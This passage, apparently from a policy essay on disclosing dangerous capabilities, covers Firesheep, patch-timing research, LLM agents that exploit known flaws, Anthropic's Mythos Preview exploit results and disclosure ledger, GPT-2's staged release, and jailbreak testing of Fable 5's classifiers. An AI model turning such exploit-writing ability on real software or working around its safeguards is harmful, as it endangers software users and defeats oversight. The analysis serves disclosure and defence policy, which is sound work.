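In 2010 many large websites encrypted little beyond the login page. Anyone on the same open wireless network could intercept the data that kept a visitor logged in and use that person's account. On 24 October Butler (2010) released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that did this at the click of a button, and argued that websites had for too long ignored their duty to protect users.

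The weakness had worried security experts for years, as Esguerra wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Earlier tools could already take over accounts, but The Harvard Crimson (2010) noted that they required at least some basic knowledge, whereas a roommate could learn Firesheep in minutes. Butler's release therefore revealed almost nothing new about the weakness or how to exploit it, but it gave novices a tool they could use for the attack.

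Websites responded at different speeds. Within three weeks, GitHub, Dropbox and two smaller services had taken steps to protect their users, according to Butler's *Firesheep, three weeks later*. Facebook announced plans to encrypt whole sessions, The Register (2010) reported. It offered encryption as an option in January 2011 and made it the default for everyone in 2013. Twitter said in November 2010 that its switch to encryption was months away, according to The Harvard Crimson (2010). It offered the option in March 2011 and made it the default in early 2012.

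Large sites were probably going to encrypt everything eventually, but Firesheep gave them a reason to do it sooner. Google had encrypted Gmail by default since January 2010, and Microsoft had announced the same upgrade for Hotmail before Firesheep came out. Nobody counted how many people lost control of an account before the sites finished encrypting. A Harvard Crimson editorial, *A Woolly Decision* (2010), approved of Butler's motive but called the manner of release damaging. Butler answered such complaints in *Firesheep, a week later* by saying that people were using the tool to test their own security, and that nobody should dictate what software other people run.

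Of the demonstrations covered so far, this one has the strongest case for releasing the tool itself. The websites knew about the danger, the repair was well understood, and each site could apply it for all its users at once. Years of warnings had not been enough. The case is weaker because Butler set no deadline. Sites that could protect their users three weeks after the release could presumably have done so before it, if Butler had shown them the tool privately and given them a date. Facebook and Twitter would have missed any ordinary deadline, but Butler would then have had a better justification for releasing the tool.

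### Measuring the effect on makers and attackers

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested Schneier's claim about makers in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, to compare how fast makers released patches before and after disclosure. After disclosure, a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a 2% daily chance while the flaw was secret would become about 5%, cutting the average wait from 50 days to 20. Finders choose what to disclose and when, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of flaw that becomes public early.

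In a companion theoretical paper, *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that sets the deadline and a maker that decides when to release its patch. The maker normally takes longer than is best for society, for the reason Schneier gave. The best policy therefore gives makers some protected time, but less than they would like. A longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch.

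Project Zero's records are consistent with the theory. By February 2015, makers had fixed 154 flaws, 85% of them within 90 days (Google, 2015). Over the team's lifetime to July 2025, 95 of 2,131 flaws became public without a patch, so 95.5% were patched in time, counting extensions. One company responded 40% faster than it had seven years earlier. However, there is no comparison group, and Project Zero concedes that some companies have put its reports ahead of those from people who set no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

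The effect on attackers is harder to measure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, recorded attacks on decoy computers. Attacks fell at first and then slowly rose after a software maker patched a flaw that was already public, but they jumped after a patch for an undisclosed flaw. A skilled reader can work out the flaw from the changes in the patch, so releasing a patch for a secret flaw also discloses the flaw.

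Public exploit code is fairly rare. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found it for about 4% of publicly listed flaws within a year. Attackers also exploit flaws without it. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020) found published code for only about half of the exploited flaws they studied. A rule against publishing exploits would therefore leave a large share of attacks untouched.

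The strongest evidence against early publication comes from a 2020 study by Kenna Security, a company that helped firms decide what to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The study examined 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. When exploit code came out before a patch, attackers had a head start of about 47 days. This supports the usual practice of releasing the patch before the code, but it doesn't show that the code caused all of the head start, since people also publish exploit code because attackers are already using the flaw.

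Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that the average gap between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. By the time a finder publishes an exploit 30 or 45 days after a patch, the fastest attackers often already have one, but the delay still hinders slower attackers.

Project Zero publishes exploit code, and defends this on the grounds that it usually publishes only one part of an attack that needs several. An attacker still has a lot of work to do, and anyone able to do that work could have found another flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for people skilled enough to use published code but not skilled enough to manage without it, and on Project Zero's argument almost nobody is in that zone. The argument depends on the remaining work being difficult.

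### Agents that exploit known flaws

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported, in *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-Day Vulnerabilities*, that an AI agent could do much of this work. They tested agents on 15 publicly known flaws in websites, Python packages and other software. Given the official description of each flaw, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87%. GPT-3.5, several open-weight models and two standard scanning programs exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 7%.

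The team described the agent, which took 91 lines of code, but at OpenAI's request withheld its prompt (the written instructions to the model), offering to share it with people who asked. This resembled coordinated disclosure with OpenAI in the software maker's place, except that OpenAI had nothing to patch in 90 days. The makers of the vulnerable software had already been told about the flaws, and GPT-4 was on public sale, so anyone without the prompt only had to write their own.

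Withholding the prompt also made the result harder to check. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for most of the 15 flaws were already online and that the agent could search the web, so it might have found attacks instead of devising them. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, but the agent could still have searched for exploits for them. Readers with the full prompt and the agent's logs could have settled the question quickly.

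Later models made the prompt irrelevant. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026) that Anthropic's researchers started their searches with a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. They also repeated an experiment on Firefox flaws that the browser's developers had already repaired. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these were not complete attacks.

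Mythos Preview also turned public patches into exploits without human help, given a flaw's public identifier and the code that fixed it. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but by October the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could also turn Firefox's fixes into exploits cheaply. This weakens both of Project Zero's assumptions, because the remaining work no longer takes much time or money and is no longer limited mostly to people who could have found a flaw themselves.

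### PromptLock

Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment for their release. On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to use an AI model to write its own code while running, which it named PromptLock. ESET cautioned that it had seen no real attacks using the program, which looked like a prototype. News reports mostly repeated the claim that PromptLock was the first of its kind and presented it as the work of criminals.

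The program came from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues had built it as a proof of concept. *Ransomware 3.0*, their paper describing it, appeared a couple of days after ESET's announcement. While testing the program, they had uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs and shares them with security companies. ESET's analysts found it there. ESET corrected its account once the university explained.

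The three layers came out in the wrong order. The artifact reached outsiders first, without a label, and then people who had misunderstood its origin made the claim. The university said that the program would not work outside the laboratory, so the mistake probably harmed nobody, but companies spent time on a threat that didn't exist and the public heard a false claim about what criminals were doing. The researchers could have avoided this by testing offline or by naming the university in the file. A hash commitment published before the tests would have let them prove authorship within minutes.

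They also had no maker to report the result to. The prototype used an open-weight model that anyone can download, and it didn't depend on one flaw in one product. Antivirus companies were the closest to a responsible party, and they learned of the program by accident.

### Hashes for thousands of flaws

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to a group of companies that maintain important software, found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. When Carlini and colleagues announced its results in April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. The researchers wanted credit for the rest without exposing users, so they published a hash commitment for each of 15 documents behind their claims. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

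A hash commitment proves less than the zero-knowledge proof Google used for its quantum circuits. Carlini and colleagues say that the hashed files could be empty, and readers can't tell whether a hashed document supports the claim until it is published. The main use of a hash commitment is to let readers check whether a promise to publish was kept. If Anthropic had never published the hashed documents, everyone could have seen that it broke its promise.

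It is partly unclear whether Anthropic opened them on time. In July all 15 were still closed, which the terms allowed, because even a flaw reported on the day of the announcement would not fall due until 20 August. Anthropic started a larger ledger in May, but it can't be used to check these 15. Its hashes are longer and were made from different documents than the April ones, so nobody can look up an April hash in it.

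About three weeks after the ledger's launch, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity's review for the security company VulnCheck, found that ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline but had not been made public. Another 168 would reach the deadline within a month. The ledger also lacked the one officially numbered flaw that Anthropic had publicly credited to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since added it and updated the ledger many times.

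By 2 November the dashboard listed 95 of the 230 official records, known as CVEs, that numbering authorities had issued for its findings. It listed a CVE only after the flaw's disclosure period had ended and the authority had published the record. By then all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported up to 22 May were past 135 days, the longest ordinary wait. The gap between these flaws and the public records suggests that the schedule is hard to keep at this scale, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke it, because many flaws never receive a CVE and Anthropic can extend deadlines.

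The ledger's design is better than its early record. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry begins as a hash with a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after telling the software's maintainers, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends. It never deletes a hash, so readers can see how long it held a finding before reporting it and can later check that nobody has changed the details. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing its details, only the hash and date remain, so outsiders can't check whether it had a good reason.

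### Finding outruns repair

Human checking was the first bottleneck. Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports, so Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report. By 22 May the firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

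At that point Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said the number of patches was also low because most of the 90-day periods had barely started and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

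Five months later the first reason no longer applied. The dashboard counts flaws of every severity, so its November totals (Anthropic, 2026) must be compared with the May totals for all severities, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a mailing list for open-source security in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
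| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported and not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic added about 150 reports a week, after removing duplicates, and maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic probably misses some unannounced patches. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's check.

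In April, Carlini and colleagues described a process in which professionals validated the most serious flaws before Anthropic reported them. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had gone through those firms. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, often because maintainers wanted findings sooner. Maintainers had replied to about 71% of all reports.

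Companies that own their code do much better at repairing it. In April and May, Mozilla repaired 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox. In three weeks, corporate customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own programs. Mosk found no slowdown among the firms with access to Mythos Preview. The shortage is mostly of people to repair software that many companies use but none owns.

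Money and staff are the obvious remedy. On 25 June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source projects (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). Anthropic is also shifting its help from finding flaws to fixing them, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In May it began letting its partners share their findings outside the programme, including with open-source maintainers (Quartz, 2026). Sharing helps maintainers who would not otherwise have heard of a flaw, but it also adds to their queue.

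### Shorter deadlines for slower repairs

Anthropic's new terms cut the time allowed for repairing serious flaws from 90 days to 30, just as maintainers are asking for more time. There is a good argument for the change, since a deadline should be shorter when other people are likely to find the same flaw soon. The old estimate of that chance, 5.7% a year, is probably much too low now. The table below shows the risk that someone else finds the flaw during the waiting period, assuming the chance is spread evenly over time. The second row is an illustration.

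| Chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year | Within 90 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 6% |

At the old rate of rediscovery, keeping a flaw secret for three months was only slightly riskier than keeping it secret for one. At the higher rate, if a maker takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw, its users face a one-in-six chance that somebody else has found it by then.

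A deadline reduces that risk only if it makes the patch arrive sooner. Of the 57 repairs on Project Zero's 2026 list, only 19 took 30 days or less, and most of those came from companies with paid security staff or from well-organised projects. Even with the 14-day extension Anthropic offers makers who are close to a patch, about half would have missed a 30-day deadline. Makers would hurry somewhat, as they did for Project Zero. But volunteers with hundreds of reports queued can't hurry much, and publishing the details of a flaw they haven't reached would help attackers without producing a patch.

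Anthropic seems to expect this. It promises to agree on a pace with any project before sending it a large number of reports, and says it may extend deadlines for unusually difficult repairs. This probably moves the wait to before the report, when a flaw has no deadline and the maintainer can't start fixing it. In November, nobody had checked most of the 37,966 candidate findings. The public can see how long a finding has waited only if it is one of the 7,349 in the ledger.

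Now that finding flaws is no longer the slow part, the number of days in a disclosure policy is a weaker guide to how long users stay exposed. A finder with a hundred serious flaws to report to a project that can repair ten a month could do more good by sending the ten worst, each with a proposed patch, than by reporting all hundred and setting a deadline for each. Withholding the other ninety keeps them secret from the maintainers as well as from attackers, and other people may find them first with their own models.

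### Abilities without a maker

A repair deadline is useful only if someone can make the repair. A report about a flaw in Firefox goes to Mozilla, which can write a patch and send it to nearly every user. Firesheep fit this model less well because hundreds of websites had the same weakness, but each could still repair its own site. The Illinois agent attacked flaws that had all been reported to the software's makers, but any patches had not reached everyone. Its new element was cheap labour for attackers, which no software maker could remove.

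The same is true of Mythos Preview. Anthropic could report each flaw it found to the right maintainer, but it had no one to report the broader problem to, which was that a model could now find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. This affected the owners of all software, and their only general defence was to patch faster, which Anthropic advised everybody to do. Anthropic could still control access to the model because it owned the weights. But it expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so restricting access gave software owners only limited time, much like a long disclosure deadline, and nobody could promise that the repairs would be finished by then.

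## Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, publishing a small version in February 2019 and three larger ones over the next nine months. Anthropic instead widened access to Mythos Preview in stages, giving the full model to about 50 chosen organisations in April 2026 and adding others later. Both developers wanted time to study the dangers and hoped that other people would use that time to prepare. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), staged releases have no standard timetable, though substantial research on a system's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

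### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper describing it and released the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the release, explains that the company withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI was also concerned that disinformation campaigns would become cheaper, but was unsure how to describe that risk.

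The table gives each version's size in parameters, the individual trained numbers in its weights, and how credible readers found its text.

| Parameters | Released | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Not scored |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who had early access to the larger versions. In their first study, GPT-2 continued a *New York Times* article from its opening, and the researchers kept the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. They then replaced the hand-picking with a script that only screened out obvious faults, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers rated the text for clarity, accuracy and believability. Many noticed mistakes but excused them because the story sounded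 plausible.

OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest. That comparison is the right one for judging only what the last step adds. But the largest version scored 0.84 points more than the 355-million version that the public had in May, and small increases can add up to a large one if a developer compares each version only with the one before. In August, in the post announcing the release of the 774-million version, OpenAI had written that Cornell's results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

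Three other American institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The most worrying result came from researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, who trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The retrained models wrote consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing by mistake, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred were grounds for suspecting an account. OpenAI had said that a partner's findings might change its plans, but it still published the largest version, with the weights that such retraining requires.

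The other main finding was that detection would not be enough. By November OpenAI had built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but it thought a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy. If a website receives a million posts and 10,000 are machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds catches 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 posts by real people. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. OpenAI therefore advised websites to use other signals as well, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an address.

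### Replications, and the case for releasing Grover

OpenAI withheld only the model itself and made the method public from the first day, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could rebuild it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. One was a pair of Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who published their replica that month under a title saying they had made it "because you can too".

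Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced a similar plan and dropped it after talking to other researchers. Leahy's published explanation was mostly about setting a precedent, so that researchers would be in the habit of holding back by the time somebody built a really dangerous model. The decision gave no protection against GPT-2, since the Brown replica came out within months, but others also held back. Most of the groups that had replicated the model did not publish it, and the startup AI21 Labs released its own text generator only in a size equal to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

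The norm did not last long. Other developers had released larger language models by November, and OpenAI said it was completing its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release. OpenAI also admitted that it had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had progressed, although the value of each month of delay depended on this.

Grover's developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that releasing a fake news generator would help defenders. Their largest model recognised text by Grover models 92% of the time, and they concluded that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself. If that were so, Grover would have no good use except defence, and defenders would need access to it.

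Solaiman and colleagues found evidence against the premise that defenders need the generator itself to detect its output. A detector built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, recognised GPT-2's output better than a detector built on a GPT-2 model of similar size. Training such a detector depends more on having samples of machine-written text than on having the generator, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions of GPT-2 in May, when it had not yet released the two largest. But detectors trained on such samples can be less accurate once someone retrains the generator. When OpenAI's researchers retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of their simpler detectors fell to 76%. A defender who has the generator can retrain it in the same way and learn what to expect.

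Grover's developers had a reasonable case for giving the model to people who build detectors. There were few such people, and the developers could reach them through private agreements. The team at first kept the large versions from the public while giving researchers early access. Its argument supports that approach better than full release.

### What became of the fear

Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no code or serious plans, and those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. The talk followed press coverage of the February announcement and had declined by mid-May, so the warning in that announcement had probably attracted most of the interest. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse".

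That was a fair summary of what anyone knew in 2019, but searching public forums is a poor way to find the most capable attackers. Solaiman and colleagues say that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Later research has borne out the concern about propaganda, though with better models. In an experiment published in 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and colleagues showed American readers either real covert propaganda or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. About 24% of people who had read neither agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with about 47% of those who read the original articles and about 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Researchers at Clemson University later studied a website with links to Russia that began using an OpenAI model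 in 2023. The site then published many more articles, and readers found them as persuasive as the earlier ones.

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed the accounts of five covert influence operations, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that its models did not seem to have brought them many more readers. Spammers have made more use of the technology. Researchers at Columbia University and the email security company Barracuda estimated that AI was writing about half of all spam by April 2025, but only about 14% of the targeted messages in which fraudsters pose as a company's managers.

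OpenAI correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but expected them several years too early. Running GPT-2 took some programming skill, and a person had to weed out its failures. Solaiman and colleagues predicted that misuse would become a substantial threat once somebody offered an easy way to produce text in bulk. In 2024, propagandists were using OpenAI's own commercial service. Holding back GPT-2 for nine months could have reduced that harm only by leading people to prepare for it, and nobody measured whether the public became warier or websites better defended between February and November 2019.

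### Mythos Preview: the evidence of danger

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders access to the model. The partners Anthropic named included large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and several firms that sell security products. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and said it did not plan to make this model generally available.

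The case for restricting the model rested on its ability to exploit software. In the Firefox experiment described above, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, compared with two by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues also had several models try each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs once, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program).

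| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at level 3 | 1 | A few |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

Each model had the same number of attempts, so the table is a better guide to skill than a count of all the flaws Mythos Preview found. Mythos Preview crashed somewhat more than twice as many programs as the older model. The larger change was that it could take complete control of a program, which the older model could not do at all.

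Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train the model to do this, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, any company that makes similar improvements will probably produce the same skill without trying to. A permanent restriction was therefore pointless, but a temporary one could let owners of important software start repairs before similar models became common.

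### How far ahead was it?

The length of the head start depends on how soon other models could do the same. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached that level in November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 across the whole interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, publicly available by June, was two or three months ahead of trend.

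Some critics had said that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview and that its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI attributes much of this criticism to flawed comparisons. Some used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners received. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the results could not reveal a real difference. On harder tests the gap was large. In one simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model succeeded in any.

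The evidence is much weaker for finding flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them. Among 21 large organisations, published flaws rated high or critical were above the 2025 level, by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI points out that the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits, and that an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones.

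The security startup AISLE argued that even small open models could have found the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. It tested such models on several of these flaws and reported that they could recognise them. The main objection is that AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, so the models never had to search for it. HoF-Bench has the same limitation.

The objection is weakened by the fact that Carlini and colleagues also started each copy of Mythos Preview on a single file, after having the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Somebody with a cheap model could also work through every file in a program. Whether this works depends on how often the model raises false alarms. If a program has 10,000 files and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly suspects 5% of sound files produces about 500 false alarms, while one that wrongly suspects 0.1% produces about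 ten. A model that called everything suspicious would recognise every flaw in AISLE's sample, so showing models only flawed code shows little about how they would do in a real search.

Mythos Preview seems to have an advantage at this point. It can often check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit, and Epoch AI concludes that its advantage in finding flaws probably comes mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. The advantage is smaller for errors in how a program handles memory, because a standard tool can confirm those automatically, whichever model proposed them. Even with Opus 4.6, none of the 112 reports sent to Firefox's developers was false.

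Carlini and colleagues searched the operating system OpenBSD for flaws in a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. An experiment that starts from the right piece of code measures a cost closer to $50 than to $20,000.

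### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptic was Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program built into a great many other products. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of waiting, somebody else ran the model on curl instead. It found one confirmed low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing".

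The result is informative because several other AI tools had already examined curl, and Mythos Preview found hardly anything they had missed. But curl is also one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been very little left for any tool to find. In that case, an excellent tool and a fairly good one would have produced similar results.

The Firefox results suggest the opposite. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average. A browser is a far larger program than curl, so it has more places where flaws could be. Mozilla judged that the model was as good as an elite researcher but had found no entirely new kind of flaw. Mythos Preview was most likely a moderate improvement at finding flaws and a very large one at exploiting them, so the head start probably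 mattered mainly for exploitation.

Stenberg's view of Anthropic's later tools has not softened much. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg wrote that the bugs reported by Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects were trivial and that no user had ever run into most of them. Stenberg also suggested that curl might reconsider taking part.

### The leak on the first day

Outsiders were using Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported two weeks later. They belonged to a private chat group that collects information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, and someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor seems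 to have helped. Anthropic said that the access came through a contractor's systems and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

The group reportedly used the model to build simple websites, but that harmless outcome was luck. The restriction had failed at its weakest point, which was not one of the chosen partners. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner raises the risk of an early leak. If each of 50 organisations has a 2% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 200 organisations it is about 98%.

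That leak only gave people access to the model, though, and Anthropic could cut that access off. In 2022, Stability AI let people use the image generator Stable Diffusion on its servers while it prepared to publish the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days and nobody could take them back. A plan to widen access over many months can survive a leak only if the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls.

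### From fifty organisations to everyone

About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, and also restricted access to it. By June OpenAI was vetting security researchers before giving them its models with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, many in industries that had few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers would probably need the strongest tools, but that it could not give them general access until somebody developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, which to its knowledge nobody had yet done.

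A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released such a model to everyone as Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, launched the same day, is the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some harmless requests would get caught. Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both models cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept records of all use for 30 days to detect abuse.

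The change of position within a week was probably less abrupt than it looks. Anthropic had said in April that it would try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and it had spent weeks testing the safeguards for Fable. Outside testers had worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any request, although the AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one. But readers of the 2 June post could not have guessed that the next stage was days away, because Anthropic had never said what test the safeguards would need to pass.

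The US government apparently applied a different test. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not do that quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter, which came from the Commerce Department.

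Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the government lifted the controls at the end of the month and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI in the same period to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

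| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security teams that apply and pass vetting |
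| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

In August Anthropic also built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for scanning code, and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The October programme has three levels of access, and the original partners moved to the one called Specialized Access. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

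As of December 2026, anyone can use the current model in its guarded form, Fable 5.2. Organisations can apply to use it with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5.2, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Axios reported in November that some staff at AI companies have doubts about releasing the newer models.

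Models sold with safeguards have also overtaken Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell. Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time on a test of complete simulated attacks, while Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scores 68% with its safeguards off. The tasks may have changed in the meantime, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a gap that large probably reflects real progress. In April, Anthropic controlled access by invitation; general access now depends on classifiers that hold up under attack.

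### What the developers learned between stages

OpenAI used the nine months of its staged release mainly to study the model. It learned that the model's size made less difference to readers than expected, that retraining could make the model produce propaganda, and that detectors of generated text would not be good enough. The first finding affected a release decision. The other two were arguments for caution, but the release went ahead on schedule.

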